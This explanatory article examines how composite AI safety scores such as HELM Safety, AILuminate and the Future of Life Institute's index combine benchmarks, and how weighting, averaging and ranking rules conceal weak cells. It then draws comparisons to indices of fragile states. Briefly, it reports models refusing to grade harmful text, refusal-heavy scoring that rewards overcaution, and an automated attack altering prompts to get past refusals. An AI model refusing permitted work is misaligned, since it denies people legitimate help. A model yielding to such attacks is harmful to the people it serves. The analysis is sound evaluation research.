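# What aggregate AI safety and robustness scores conceal about users, harms and perturbations

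## How a composite safety score is built

A composite safety score is a single number, grade or rank that combines several measurements of how an AI system behaves, called its components. Most components are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a rule for marking the replies. Developers quote composite scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to compare products because one number is easier to compare than many. The meaning of a score depends on a series of choices, most of which can't be seen in the score itself.

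HELM Safety, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2024, is a convenient example because its developers published each step. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined five existing benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and tested 24 language models on them. The number of models later grew to 81. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since 1 June 2026, the volunteers who now maintain the project do not add new evaluations to its leaderboards.

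### From one request to a pass rate

The smallest unit of a composite safety score is the item, which consists of one test request and the rule for marking the reply. One item in SimpleSafetyTests, the bluntest of the five benchmarks, asks for an email persuading strangers to give the sender their money. Kaiyom and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo both complied, with a caveat that the request might be unethical, and refused every other request in the set.

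A judge decides whether such a reply is a failure. For four of the five benchmarks, the judges are two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and the HELM team averages their scores. Choosing judges was difficult because a model trained to avoid harmful text may refuse to grade it. When the team tested judges on one weak model's replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of them, while GPT-4o graded them all. The fifth benchmark, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, so it needs no judge, and a program checks the chosen letter.

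A mark often falls between pass and fail. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran the first version of HELM Safety on small models, using marks of 0 for a harmful reply, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a safe one. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 0.5 means the model neither complied nor explicitly refused, which for a small model can mean it produced gibberish. GPT-4o gave this middle mark to 55% of the HarmBench replies from 16 small models. Shaik and colleagues then recounted the middle marks for the same replies in several defensible ways (as 0, as 1, as partial credit, or not at all), and the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged more than seven places. On SimpleSafetyTests, where 6% of replies got the middle mark, the gap was under one place. Larger models get far fewer middle marks, so the problem mostly affects small models.

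The pass rate is the share of items a model passes or, where partial marks count, the average mark. Counting passes also requires a threshold. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), a psychometric audit of HELM Safety, counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect mark. Under that rule, the 81 models passed 67% of HarmBench on average.

### From pass rates to a rank

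Normalisation puts the results on a common scale, which in HELM Safety runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less risk. For instance, a rating r on a one-to-five rubric becomes (r − 1)/4. A measure on which lower is better, such as the rate at which a model lies under pressure, must be inverted first so that lying doesn't raise the model's score.

A component's weight is its multiplier in the composite. HELM Safety takes a plain mean of five benchmarks, so each has a weight of one fifth. This also implicitly sets the weight of each item. In Stanford AIMS Lab's pages on the leaderboard's item-level results, *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 100 items and *BBQ* lists 999, so one SimpleSafetyTests item counts about ten times as much as one BBQ item. A model that fails outright on the email to strangers loses 0.01 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.002 on the composite.

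The table lists these weights beside the scores of xAI's Grok-4 from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 results page, *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark*.

| Benchmark | What the items are | Items | Weight of one item | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of many kinds | 400 | 0.050% | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests about severe harms | 100 | 0.200% | 0.92 |
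| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that test for social bias | 999 | 0.020% | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Prompts from people's attempts to provoke harmful replies | 995 | 0.020% | 0.96 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, with unsafe lookalikes | 450 | 0.044% | 0.97 |

Grok-4's five benchmark scores average 0.84, the figure on the HELM leaderboard. If the HELM team had pooled all 2,944 items and weighted them equally, the same replies would have scored about 0.88, because HarmBench, where Grok-4 did badly, holds only 14% of the items. The first figure measures average performance across benchmarks and the second across items, so neither is the single correct score.

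Item counts also set the weights within a benchmark. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. Reproducing protected text therefore counts nearly twice as much towards the HarmBench score as helping with a chemical or biological threat, a ratio that probably no one would have chosen deliberately.

Sorting the means gives the rank. In November 2025 GPT-5 led with 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 0.97, and Grok-4 came last of the six models with results. Some schemes also turn the number into a grade. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, uses a five-tier scale from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each of 12 kinds of hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Non-experts can read a grade at a glance, but grades exaggerate the difference between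 two systems on either side of a boundary and hide the difference between two at opposite ends of a tier.

An average can leave out a benchmark and still look complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reprints HELM Safety results from 31 May 2026 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 both average 0.87. Grok's figure is the mean of all five benchmarks. Gemini's five scores, including 0.00 for BBQ accuracy, average 0.70, and the printed 0.87 matches the mean of the four without BBQ. The two models' equal averages therefore come from different sets of tests. Dropping BBQ may well have been sensible. Guessing among three options would get about a third of the answers right, so a zero suggests that the answers were in the wrong format. Shaik and colleagues saw this happen when a small DeepSeek model kept replying with words such as "Okay" where the program expected a letter.

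### Cells, coverage and the formula

Benchmarks are one way to divide up a safety test. For asking what a score conceals, a finer division works better. Let g stand for a user group (speakers of one language, say), h for a type of harm, and p for a perturbation, meaning a change to the input or the setting under which the system ought to stay safe. One combination of the three is a cell, and each cell has its own pass rate s(g,h,p). The composite is then

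S = Σ w(g,h,p) × s(g,h,p)

where the sum runs over all cells and the weights w are zero or more and add up to one. If the testers pool their items, a cell's weight is its share of the items. If they average benchmarks, as in HELM Safety, a cell's weight is its share of each benchmark's items, averaged over the benchmarks. Other kinds of mean would combine the cells differently, but the arithmetic mean is the usual choice.

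Coverage is the set of cells that a test samples. An untested cell has weight zero, so S is the same whether that cell's true pass rate is 0% or 100%. The first version of AILuminate tests only English prompts in exchanges of one request and one reply, so every cell for Hindi speakers has weight zero in its grades, as does every harm that emerges only over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues state both limits, but someone who sees only the grade "Excellent" would not learn about them.

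### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test covers two languages (English and Swahili), two harms (fraud and self-harm) and two wordings (a plain request, and the same request disguised as fiction). Each of the eight combinations is a cell. Model A passes 90% of the items in every cell. Model B passes 98% in seven cells and 34% in the eighth.

| Language and harm | A, plain | A, disguised | B, plain | B, disguised |
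|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, fraud | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| English, self-harm | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Swahili, fraud | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Swahili, self-harm | 90% | 90% | 98% | 34% |

With equal weights, B's score is (7 × 98 + 34)/8 = 90%, the same as A's. But when a Swahili speaker asks about self-harm in the form of a story, B replies unsafely about two times in three, compared with one time in ten for A.

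The weight of the weak cell decides which model looks better. If that cell has weight w and the others share the rest, B's score is 98 − 64w, and the models tie at w = 1/8. If the testers had trouble finding Swahili items and the weak cell holds only 1% of the total, B scores 97.4% and beats A easily. If the cell holds half the items, B drops to 66%, though neither model has changed. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because choosing them means counting a disguised request about self-harm in Swahili exactly as much as a plain request about fraud in English.

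### How a weakness drops out of sight

If the testers write no items for the cell where Model B is weak, the weakness does not affect the score at all, and B scores 98%. Such gaps are common. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, such as jailbreaks with fixed prompts. Kaiyom and colleagues expect even the models at the top of their own leaderboard to behave unsafely in some situations that their tests do not cover.

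An average can also hide the result for a cell that was tested. In the HELM Safety results of May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 have nearly the same overall score, 0.80 and 0.81. But V4 Pro got 0.49 on BBQ and 0.90 on XSTest, whereas GLM 5.1 got 1.00 on BBQ and 0.46 on XSTest. Someone choosing a model to screen job applications would weigh those results very differently from someone choosing one for a health helpline.

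The third possibility is that every cell is present but the marks measure something other than harm, usually refusal. AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark in the Future of Life Institute's evidence, scores a model by the percentage of its 5,694 requests that the model appropriately refuses. Refusals are easy to count, but counting them doesn't measure what happens to people afterwards. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity scores, which can be halved without halving the harm. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or a fail, so a model can lose as many marks for a rude joke as for a working recipe for poison. Refusal rates can also reward excessive caution, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a set of harmful requests. The XSTest benchmark exists partly to catch this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* explains that it pairs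 harmless prompts with unsafe lookalikes so that models also lose marks for being too cautious.

These faults need different remedies. Publishing the result for each cell shows the differences that the average hides, but it cannot supply results for cells that have no items or turn a count of refusals into a measure of harm.

### Safety and robustness

Safety is about whether a system's behaviour is harmful, while robustness is about whether that behaviour holds up when the input or setting changes. A model that helped with every harmful request, however worded, would be robust but unsafe. In the formula, measuring robustness means comparing results across values of p while holding g and h fixed. Model A's pass rate stays the same when the wording changes, so A is perfectly robust to disguise, though not especially safe. Model B loses 64 points in one pairing of language and harm and none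 in the other three.

A safety score that mixes plain requests with adversarial ones, or tests only plain requests, can mislead about how a model handles both. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 attack methods to its requests, while HELM Safety puts each request to the model directly. Kaiyom and colleagues measured part of the difference by comparing nine models' HarmBench scores with their scores on a version whose prompts an automated attack had altered to get past refusals. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but the size of the drop varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.98 to 0.88, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.63 to 0.28. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from sixth to third.

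TrustLLM, an academic benchmark that the Future of Life Institute's index also uses, scores safety and robustness separately. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5 on safety (0.69 to 0.62) and slightly lower on robustness (0.67 to 0.68).

### Models, systems and companies

Scores also differ in whether they measure a model or the product built around it. HELM Safety comes close to testing a model alone. Its SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest runs used no system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. People mostly use models through products, which add such instructions and often filter inputs and outputs. AILuminate is designed to test at the product level. Ghosh and colleagues use "system under test" to mean a whole chatbot, and ask readers to treat the results strictly as measurements of systems. The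 same model could earn different grades in two companies' products, and a weak model with a good filter could outscore a stronger one without it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale (A+ is 4.3, F is 0), averaged the experts' grades within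 each domain, and averaged the domain scores to get the overall grade.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The document's results table lists OpenAI's grade as C, but the accompanying text lists it as C+. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, which is 0.02 above OpenAI's score.

Averaging the domains gives existential safety, which has four indicators, the same weight as information sharing, which has ten. HELM Safety, itself a composite of scores on single requests, is one of nine indicators under current harms. If an expert weighted those nine equally, HELM Safety would count for a ninth of that domain's grade and 1/54 of the company's overall grade. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6 Max had the highest HELM Safety average in the institute's table, 0.98, but Alibaba Cloud's overall grade was D-. The company had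 published no safety framework, which a test of its model's refusals does not measure.

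## Weights, and whether strength in one area offsets weakness in another

Models A and B tie at 90% because B's very good results in seven cells make up for its bad result in the eighth, which is called compensation. Some compensation is harmless. For example, a company that wants a model for routine work in many languages may accept a slightly weaker result in one of them. But a Swahili speaker who asks Model B about self-harm gains nothing from its excellent replies to English speakers about fraud. The formula that combines the cells determines how much compensation a composite allows, and the arithmetic mean allows a lot.

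### How the choice of mean sets compensation

The arithmetic mean adds up the weighted pass rates, Σ w × s. The geometric mean raises each pass rate to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, Π s^w. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, 1/Σ(w/s). Low pass rates have large reciprocals, so they pull it down hardest. All three belong to one family, the power means:

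M(r) = (Σ w × s^r)^(1/r)

M(r) is the arithmetic mean when r is 1 and the harmonic mean when r is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. The lower r is, the more the weakest cells count. As r approaches −∞, the composite approaches the lowest pass rate, which is the worst-cell score.

| Formula (equal weights) | Model A | Model B | Lowest weak cell that seven perfect cells can offset |
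|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.900 | 0.900 | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 0.900 | 0.859 | 43% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.900 | 0.793 | 53% |
| Mean of the two lowest cells | 0.900 | 0.660 | 80% |
| Minimum (worst-cell score) | 0.900 | 0.340 | 90% |

The last column shows how bad one cell can be before a model that is perfect everywhere else falls behind Model A. Under the arithmetic mean, such a model could reply unsafely four times in five in that cell and still tie with Model A. The geometric and harmonic means reduce how much strong cells can offset a weak one, but they still allow some offsetting.

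The choice of formula also affects which improvements raise the score most. Under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, a point gained in any cell raises the score equally. Under the geometric mean, a point gained in Model B's weak cell raises the score about 2.9 times as much as a point gained in one of its strong cells, and under the harmonic mean about 8.3 times as much, so B's developer has much more reason to fix the weak cell. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the second country's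 scores from 6 to 7 increases its geometric mean by only 4%.

In an arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights determines how many points gained on one benchmark offset a point lost on another, although people who set weights usually think of them as measures of importance. With HELM Safety's equal weights, a ten-point rise on the social-bias benchmark BBQ cancels a ten-point fall on HarmBench. Whoever chose the weights may not have intended that trade-off. If HarmBench's weight were doubled, a twenty-point rise on BBQ would still cancel the same fall.

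Adding components together also assumes that they don't interact. The OECD team cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together did substantially more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Faults in an AI system could plausibly combine in the same way. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice and also discourages people from seeing a doctor may do more harm than two chatbots that each have one of those faults.

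### What the alternatives cost

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other results are. Under a geometric mean, Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero on BBQ, probably a formatting fault, would have made its overall HELM Safety score zero. Testers can replace zeros with a small floor, but the result then depends heavily on the floor they choose. For a model with seven perfect cells and one zero, a floor of 0.01 gives a composite of 0.56 and a floor of 0.001 gives 0.42.

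HiveTrace, which publishes a leaderboard of guardrails (filters that sort content into safe and harmful), uses both harmonic and geometric means. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of safe content that a filter lets through and the share of harmful content that it catches. This works well for a pair of opposite errors, because a filter that blocked everything would score 0, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.5. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean of the datasets within each group and the geometric mean across groups, which requires every group score to be above zero. It does not publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, and warns that small differences in rank may be statistically insignificant. This uncertainty matters more with these formulas than with an arithmetic mean, because they magnify measurement errors in the lowest results.

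The opposite problem appears near the top of the scale, where the geometric mean hardly differs from the arithmetic mean. If a model passes every test in seven cells and 92% of tests in the eighth, its arithmetic mean is 0.990 and its geometric mean is 0.9896. The geometric mean is lower by less than a twentieth of a point out of 100, even though an 8% failure rate could be very serious if the eighth cell covers suicide. This happens because the geometric mean penalises only deep weaknesses heavily, regardless of the harm involved.

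The minimum doesn't let strength in one cell offset weakness in another, but chance has a large effect on it. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% in every cell and the testers use 50 items per cell. With eight cells, the lowest measured rate will average about 84%. With a hundred cells, it will average about 78%, because more cells give more chances for an unlucky result. Testers who cover more users and harms would make the same model look less safe. The minimum also reflects only the lowest cell, so a model that passed 34% of the items in all eight cells would tie with Model B.

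### Averaging the tail

A tail measure compromises by averaging a fixed share of the worst results. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied such a measure to eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers gave each model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models scored every reply without being shown which model had written it, giving a score from 0 to 1 for each of four harms: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers then combined the three judges' scores with a formula that gives a result closer to the harshest judge's score than a plain average would.

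They then combined the four harm scores, h, into what they call cumulative log-risk:

L = −Σ ln(1 − h)

A reply that scores 0.1 on each of the four harms has an L of 0.42. A reply that scores 0.9 on one harm and zero on the rest has an L of 2.30, over five times as much, though its average harm score is only a little over twice as high. L has no upper limit in principle and isn't a probability of harm. For each model, Abhishek and colleagues reported the mean of L over all prompts and its conditional value at risk at 95% (CVaR95), a measure common in finance. CVaR95 is the mean of L over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 here).

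| Model | Mean L | CVaR95 | 95% interval for CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

Abhishek and colleagues write in their abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results contain no such pair. The closest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose means are nearly equal and whose tails are 3.78 and 3.50. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that even these two differ is weak. The researchers also describe gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip", but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the interval for the difference between their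 tails includes zero.

Ranking all eleven models by tail harm instead of mean harm only swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in second and third place. Otherwise, the models that did more harm on average on these prompts also did more at their worst. SHARP therefore gives little support to the idea that averages hide large differences in the tail, although other prompts or newer models might show them.

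Buyers can still use the tail figures to set a limit. Requiring a CVaR95 of at most 4, for example, would keep five of the eleven models. The tail can also be split by type of harm. Bias accounts for 44% of the tail for Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable claims are the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, two of the tested models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the top-ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges, though leaving out any one judge changed the ranking only slightly. Second, a refusal can count as a harmless reply, so a model may have a small tail because it is unhelpful.

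### Why a weight is not an influence

A component can have a large weight and almost no effect on the ranking. Take two independent components with equal weights. Across the models in the comparison, results on the first have a standard deviation of 0.02 and results on the second 0.20. The variance of the composite is

0.5² × 0.02² + 0.5² × 0.20² = 0.0001 + 0.0100 = 0.0101

so the first component supplies about 1% of the variance and the second about 99%. Sorting the models by the composite is almost the same as sorting them by the second component alone.

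Influence is the share of the composite's variation that a component accounts for. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured it with a statistic that they call the main effect:

S = Var(E[y|x]) / Var(y)

Here y is the composite and x is one component. E[y|x] is the average composite for models with the same x. If that average varies nearly as much as y does, knowing x is nearly enough to predict y, and S is close to 1. S is also the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if x were the same for every model. For independent components in an arithmetic mean, S is w²σ² for that component divided by the sum of w²σ² over all components, where w is a component's weight and σ is its standard deviation. This formula gives the 1% and 99% in the example.

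Correlations between components also change how much each one influences the overall score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The main effects are 23% for publications and 66% for each of the others. They add up to more than 100% because each correlated component also carries information about the other. Two benchmarks that test nearly the same thing would likewise dominate a third benchmark, even with equal weights.

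The researchers calculated main effects for six published indices, including two university rankings. Weights and influence often disagreed badly.

| Index | Component | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education Supplement ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 54% |
| Times Higher Education Supplement ranking, 2008 | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 21% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
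| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

The components of the 2009 Human Development Index correlated so strongly that each ranked countries in much the same order, so the weights made little difference. In the Sustainable Society Index, some components were negatively correlated, and one with a weight of two sevenths had almost no influence. The 2010 Human Development Index was the most balanced, with equal weights on its three dimensions and main effects of 84% to 90%. Its developers had just switched to a geometric mean to limit how far strength in one dimension could offset weakness in another, but Paruolo and colleagues found that an arithmetic mean would also have been balanced.

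Changing the weights often cannot fix the mismatch. For five of the indices, the researchers looked for weights that would give each component its intended influence. For four of them, the solution included negative weights, which would make a university or country lose points for improving on those components.

A component's influence need not equal its weight. Suppose every current model refuses to help make a nerve agent. The component that tests this has no influence, as with any saturated benchmark (one that nearly every model passes), but it would expose a new model that did help. Influence depends on which models are compared and reflects where they differ, which may be on something minor. Giving the two components in the first example equal influence would require a weight of 91% on the one where the models barely differ.

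### Normalisation

Normalisation affects each benchmark's influence on the aggregate by changing how widely its scores spread. HELM Safety uses the same fixed scale for every benchmark, so those on which models differ widely keep their larger influence. Standardisation removes this difference by subtracting each component's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the two-component example, each component would then supply half the variance, but a gap of 0.02 on the first would count as much as a gap of 0.20 on the second. The smaller gap may be noise, since chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 on a benchmark of 200 items with a pass rate of 90%.

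Min–max normalisation gives the worst model on each component a 0 and the best a 1. If three models pass 90%, 94% and 98% of a benchmark's items, their normalised scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth model that passes only 50% changes those scores to 0.83, 0.92 and 1, which shrinks the gap between the weakest and strongest of the three from 1 to 0.17. If other benchmarks favour the weakest of the three, it can then overtake the strongest in the aggregate score, although neither model's results have changed. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100%, prevent this.

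A third option is to replace results with ranks. According to the OECD team, this removes the effect of outliers but loses information about levels. A model that comes first by one point looks the same as one that comes first by forty.

### How far a ranking depends on its method

Sensitivity analysis tests how much these choices matter. The handbook's main example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries by eight indicators such as patents, schooling and electricity consumption. The table shows some of the ranks of 23 countries under three methods of combining the same data, all with equal weights. The multi-criteria method compares countries in pairs by which one is ahead on each indicator, ignoring the size of the lead.

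| Country | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Multi-criteria method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |

South Korea fell from fifth to sixteenth when a geometric mean replaced the arithmetic mean. It scored high on patents and university enrolment but very low on royalties and the internet, and an arithmetic mean lets high scores offset low ones. Changing the weights while keeping the arithmetic mean left it between second and sixth place.

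Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter, so the OECD team varied several at once. They repeatedly drew at random a normalisation method, a formula for combining the indicators, a weighting scheme and one of 20 experts to supply the weights, and sometimes left out an indicator. They recalculated the ranking after each draw, then worked out how much of the variation in rankings came from each choice.

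Countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks. The formula for combining the indicators had the largest effect by itself, at about 25% of the variance in this average shift. Leaving out an indicator accounted for 15%, the choice of expert for 7%, the weighting scheme for 4% and normalisation for almost nothing. Half the variance came from interactions between choices, so testing them separately isn't enough. Fixing the formula as an arithmetic mean made the ranking much more stable, and the remaining uncertainty came mostly from the weights and the experts.

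Those percentages come from one index and one set of alternatives. The small effect of normalisation, in particular, may not carry over to a leaderboard where models' scores are close together on some benchmarks and far apart on others. More generally, people who disagree about whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another are unlikely to agree on a ranking, however carefully they set the weights.

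The handbook also reports that two of the index's eight indicators, telephones and electricity, contributed substantially to countries' scores but hardly affected the differences between them. Removing both, which together carried a quarter of the total weight, left 18 of the 23 countries' ranks unchanged and moved no country by more than two places.

### Combining ranks, and what Arrow's theorem implies

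Since benchmarks differ in scale and spread, it is tempting to discard the scores and combine only the ranks. This is the same problem as an election, with benchmarks as voters and models as candidates, and reasonable voting rules disagree. In one of the OECD team's examples, 21 indicators rank four countries:

| Number of indicators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 5 | a, c, b, d |
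| 7 | b, d, c, a |
| 6 | c, b, d, a |

Country a ranks first on eight indicators, more than any other country, but last on the other 13. The Borda count awards 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, and country b wins with 44. Condorcet's rule compares the countries in pairs, and country c wins because it beats each of the others on a majority of indicators.

Both rules also have faults. Pairwise majorities can form a cycle. If three benchmarks rank three models a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. The Borda count avoids cycles because it ranks models by total points, but the order can depend on models that nobody would choose. In another of the handbook's examples, four countries finish in the order a, b, c, d. Removing d, which came last, reverses the other three to c, b, a. Removing the worst model from an AI leaderboard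 could likewise change which model comes first.

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved that no rule escapes all such faults. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of complete rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. No such rule can always meet the following conditions:

- If every benchmark places one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
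- No single benchmark decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.

The theorem shows that each rule fails for some set of rankings, but the rankings behind a given leaderboard may cause no trouble. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) identifies several patterns under which pairwise majorities give a consistent order. One is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they lie from it in either direction. Measures of cost and accuracy might fit this pattern if the line ran from small models to large ones. The three-way cycle does not fit it, because each model in the cycle comes last on one benchmark, and the middle of three models on such a line never comes last.

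The theorem also does not rule out averaging pass rates. It applies to rules that use only the order of the models on each benchmark, while an average also uses the size of the gaps between them. With a fixed scale and fixed weights, the order of two models in an average depends only on their own results. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth a known number of points on another, so it again requires exchange rates.

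Rank methods avoid those exchange rates. The OECD team describes Condorcet's approach as non-compensatory because a large lead on one indicator cannot offset small deficits on others. But the approach can still favor a model with a serious weakness. Model B beats Model A in seven of the eight cells, so it wins under Condorcet's rule no matter how badly it fails in the eighth. Preventing serious weaknesses requires a measure that reflects their severity, or a minimum standard for each cell.

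Another response to Arrow's theorem is to accept an incomplete ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) compares optimisation algorithms using partial orders, which can leave some pairs unranked. In the strictest version, one model ranks above another only if it does at least as well in every cell and better in at least one. This needs no weights, but few pairs can be ranked when there are many cells. If two models were equally likely to win each of eight cells, independently, the chance of one winning all eight would be 1 in 128. Models A and B would remain unranked, and the buyer would have to decide whether eight extra points in each of seven cells are worth a loss of 56 in the other.

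## What indices of fragile states and disaster resilience show

Aid agencies face a choice much like the buyer's choice between Models A and B. One country may have a working civil service but be fighting a civil war, while another is peaceful but too poor to run its schools, and a ranking has to put one above the other. Researchers have ranked countries by fragility since the mid-2000s, and critics have challenged the rankings for nearly as long. Disaster researchers have also checked some of their indices against actual losses and deaths.

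A fragile state is, roughly, one that struggles to maintain order, provide basic services or keep its people's consent, although definitions vary widely. Disaster resilience is a community's ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it, and vulnerability is its susceptibility to harm. Nobody can measure these traits directly, so each index combines statistics and expert judgements that its developers believe are related to them.

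### How the Fragile States Index works

The best-known ranking is the Fragile States Index, which the Fund for Peace, an American nonprofit, has published since 2005 (until 2014 as the Failed States Index). It scores 178 countries on twelve indicators: security apparatus, factionalised elites, group grievance, economic decline, uneven development, brain drain, state legitimacy, public services, human rights and the rule of law, demographic pressures, refugees and displaced people, and external intervention. Each indicator runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more pressure on the state. The index adds the twelve scores, so the worst possible total is 120.

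Each indicator draws on three kinds of evidence. Software searches 45 to 50 million English-language articles and reports a year for phrases linked to the indicator, and each country gets a provisional score based on how prominent the issue is. Staff then add statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank. A team of social scientists also reviews the year's main events in each country. The Fund for Peace combines the three, but its account of the method does not give the rules for doing so. A panel checks that the scores are in proportion across countries. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the twelve indicator scores from the evidence, although they can recompute the total from those scores.

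### Objections to the index

The index counts some evidence more than once. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, examined the 2014 edition and found infant mortality under both demographic pressures and public services. Violence and harassment appeared under four indicators: group grievance, state legitimacy, human rights and security apparatus. If an outbreak of fighting adds one point to each of those four, it raises the total as much as a four-point rise in economic decline. Fighting also raises the refugee indicator by driving people from their homes.

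When indicators in an index overlap, their weights change, and someone who sees only the total can't tell by how much. But ACLED goes too far in saying that using overlapping indicators violates all basic statistical techniques. Averaging correlated measures is a sensible way to reduce error when they all measure the same thing, and displacement burdens a state beyond the war that caused it.

Indices also overlap with each other. Ziaja compared nine of them in *What Do Fragility Indices Measure?* (2012) and found that the four broadest all use child mortality and rely heavily on the same international data. These four, which include the Fragile States Index, also produce similar scores. This similarity doesn't confirm that the scores are right, because shared inputs would produce similar scores even if all four indices were wrong.

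The twelve indicators have equal weights, which critics say nobody has justified. ACLED argues that brain drain does not make a state fragile and that the role of demography is hotly debated, yet each counts as much as state legitimacy. Ziaja found equal weighting in most of the nine indices. One of them is the Index of State Weakness, whose developers explained that no formula exists for weighting the components of fragility. They are right, but the lack of a formula does not justify equal weights any more than other weights. They also measured every category with exactly five indicators, though the same number is unlikely to be best for all of them.

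Perhaps the most serious complaint is that the ranking adds up scores for unlike problems, so enough points for poverty can outweigh a war. In 2014 Malawi ranked as more fragile than Libya. Malawi had been through a corruption scandal and a hotly contested but largely peaceful election, after which power changed hands, and it had pockets of deepening poverty. Libya was more developed than the African average, but over a dozen armed groups were trying to destabilise its government, and Benghazi was one of the most violent places in Africa.

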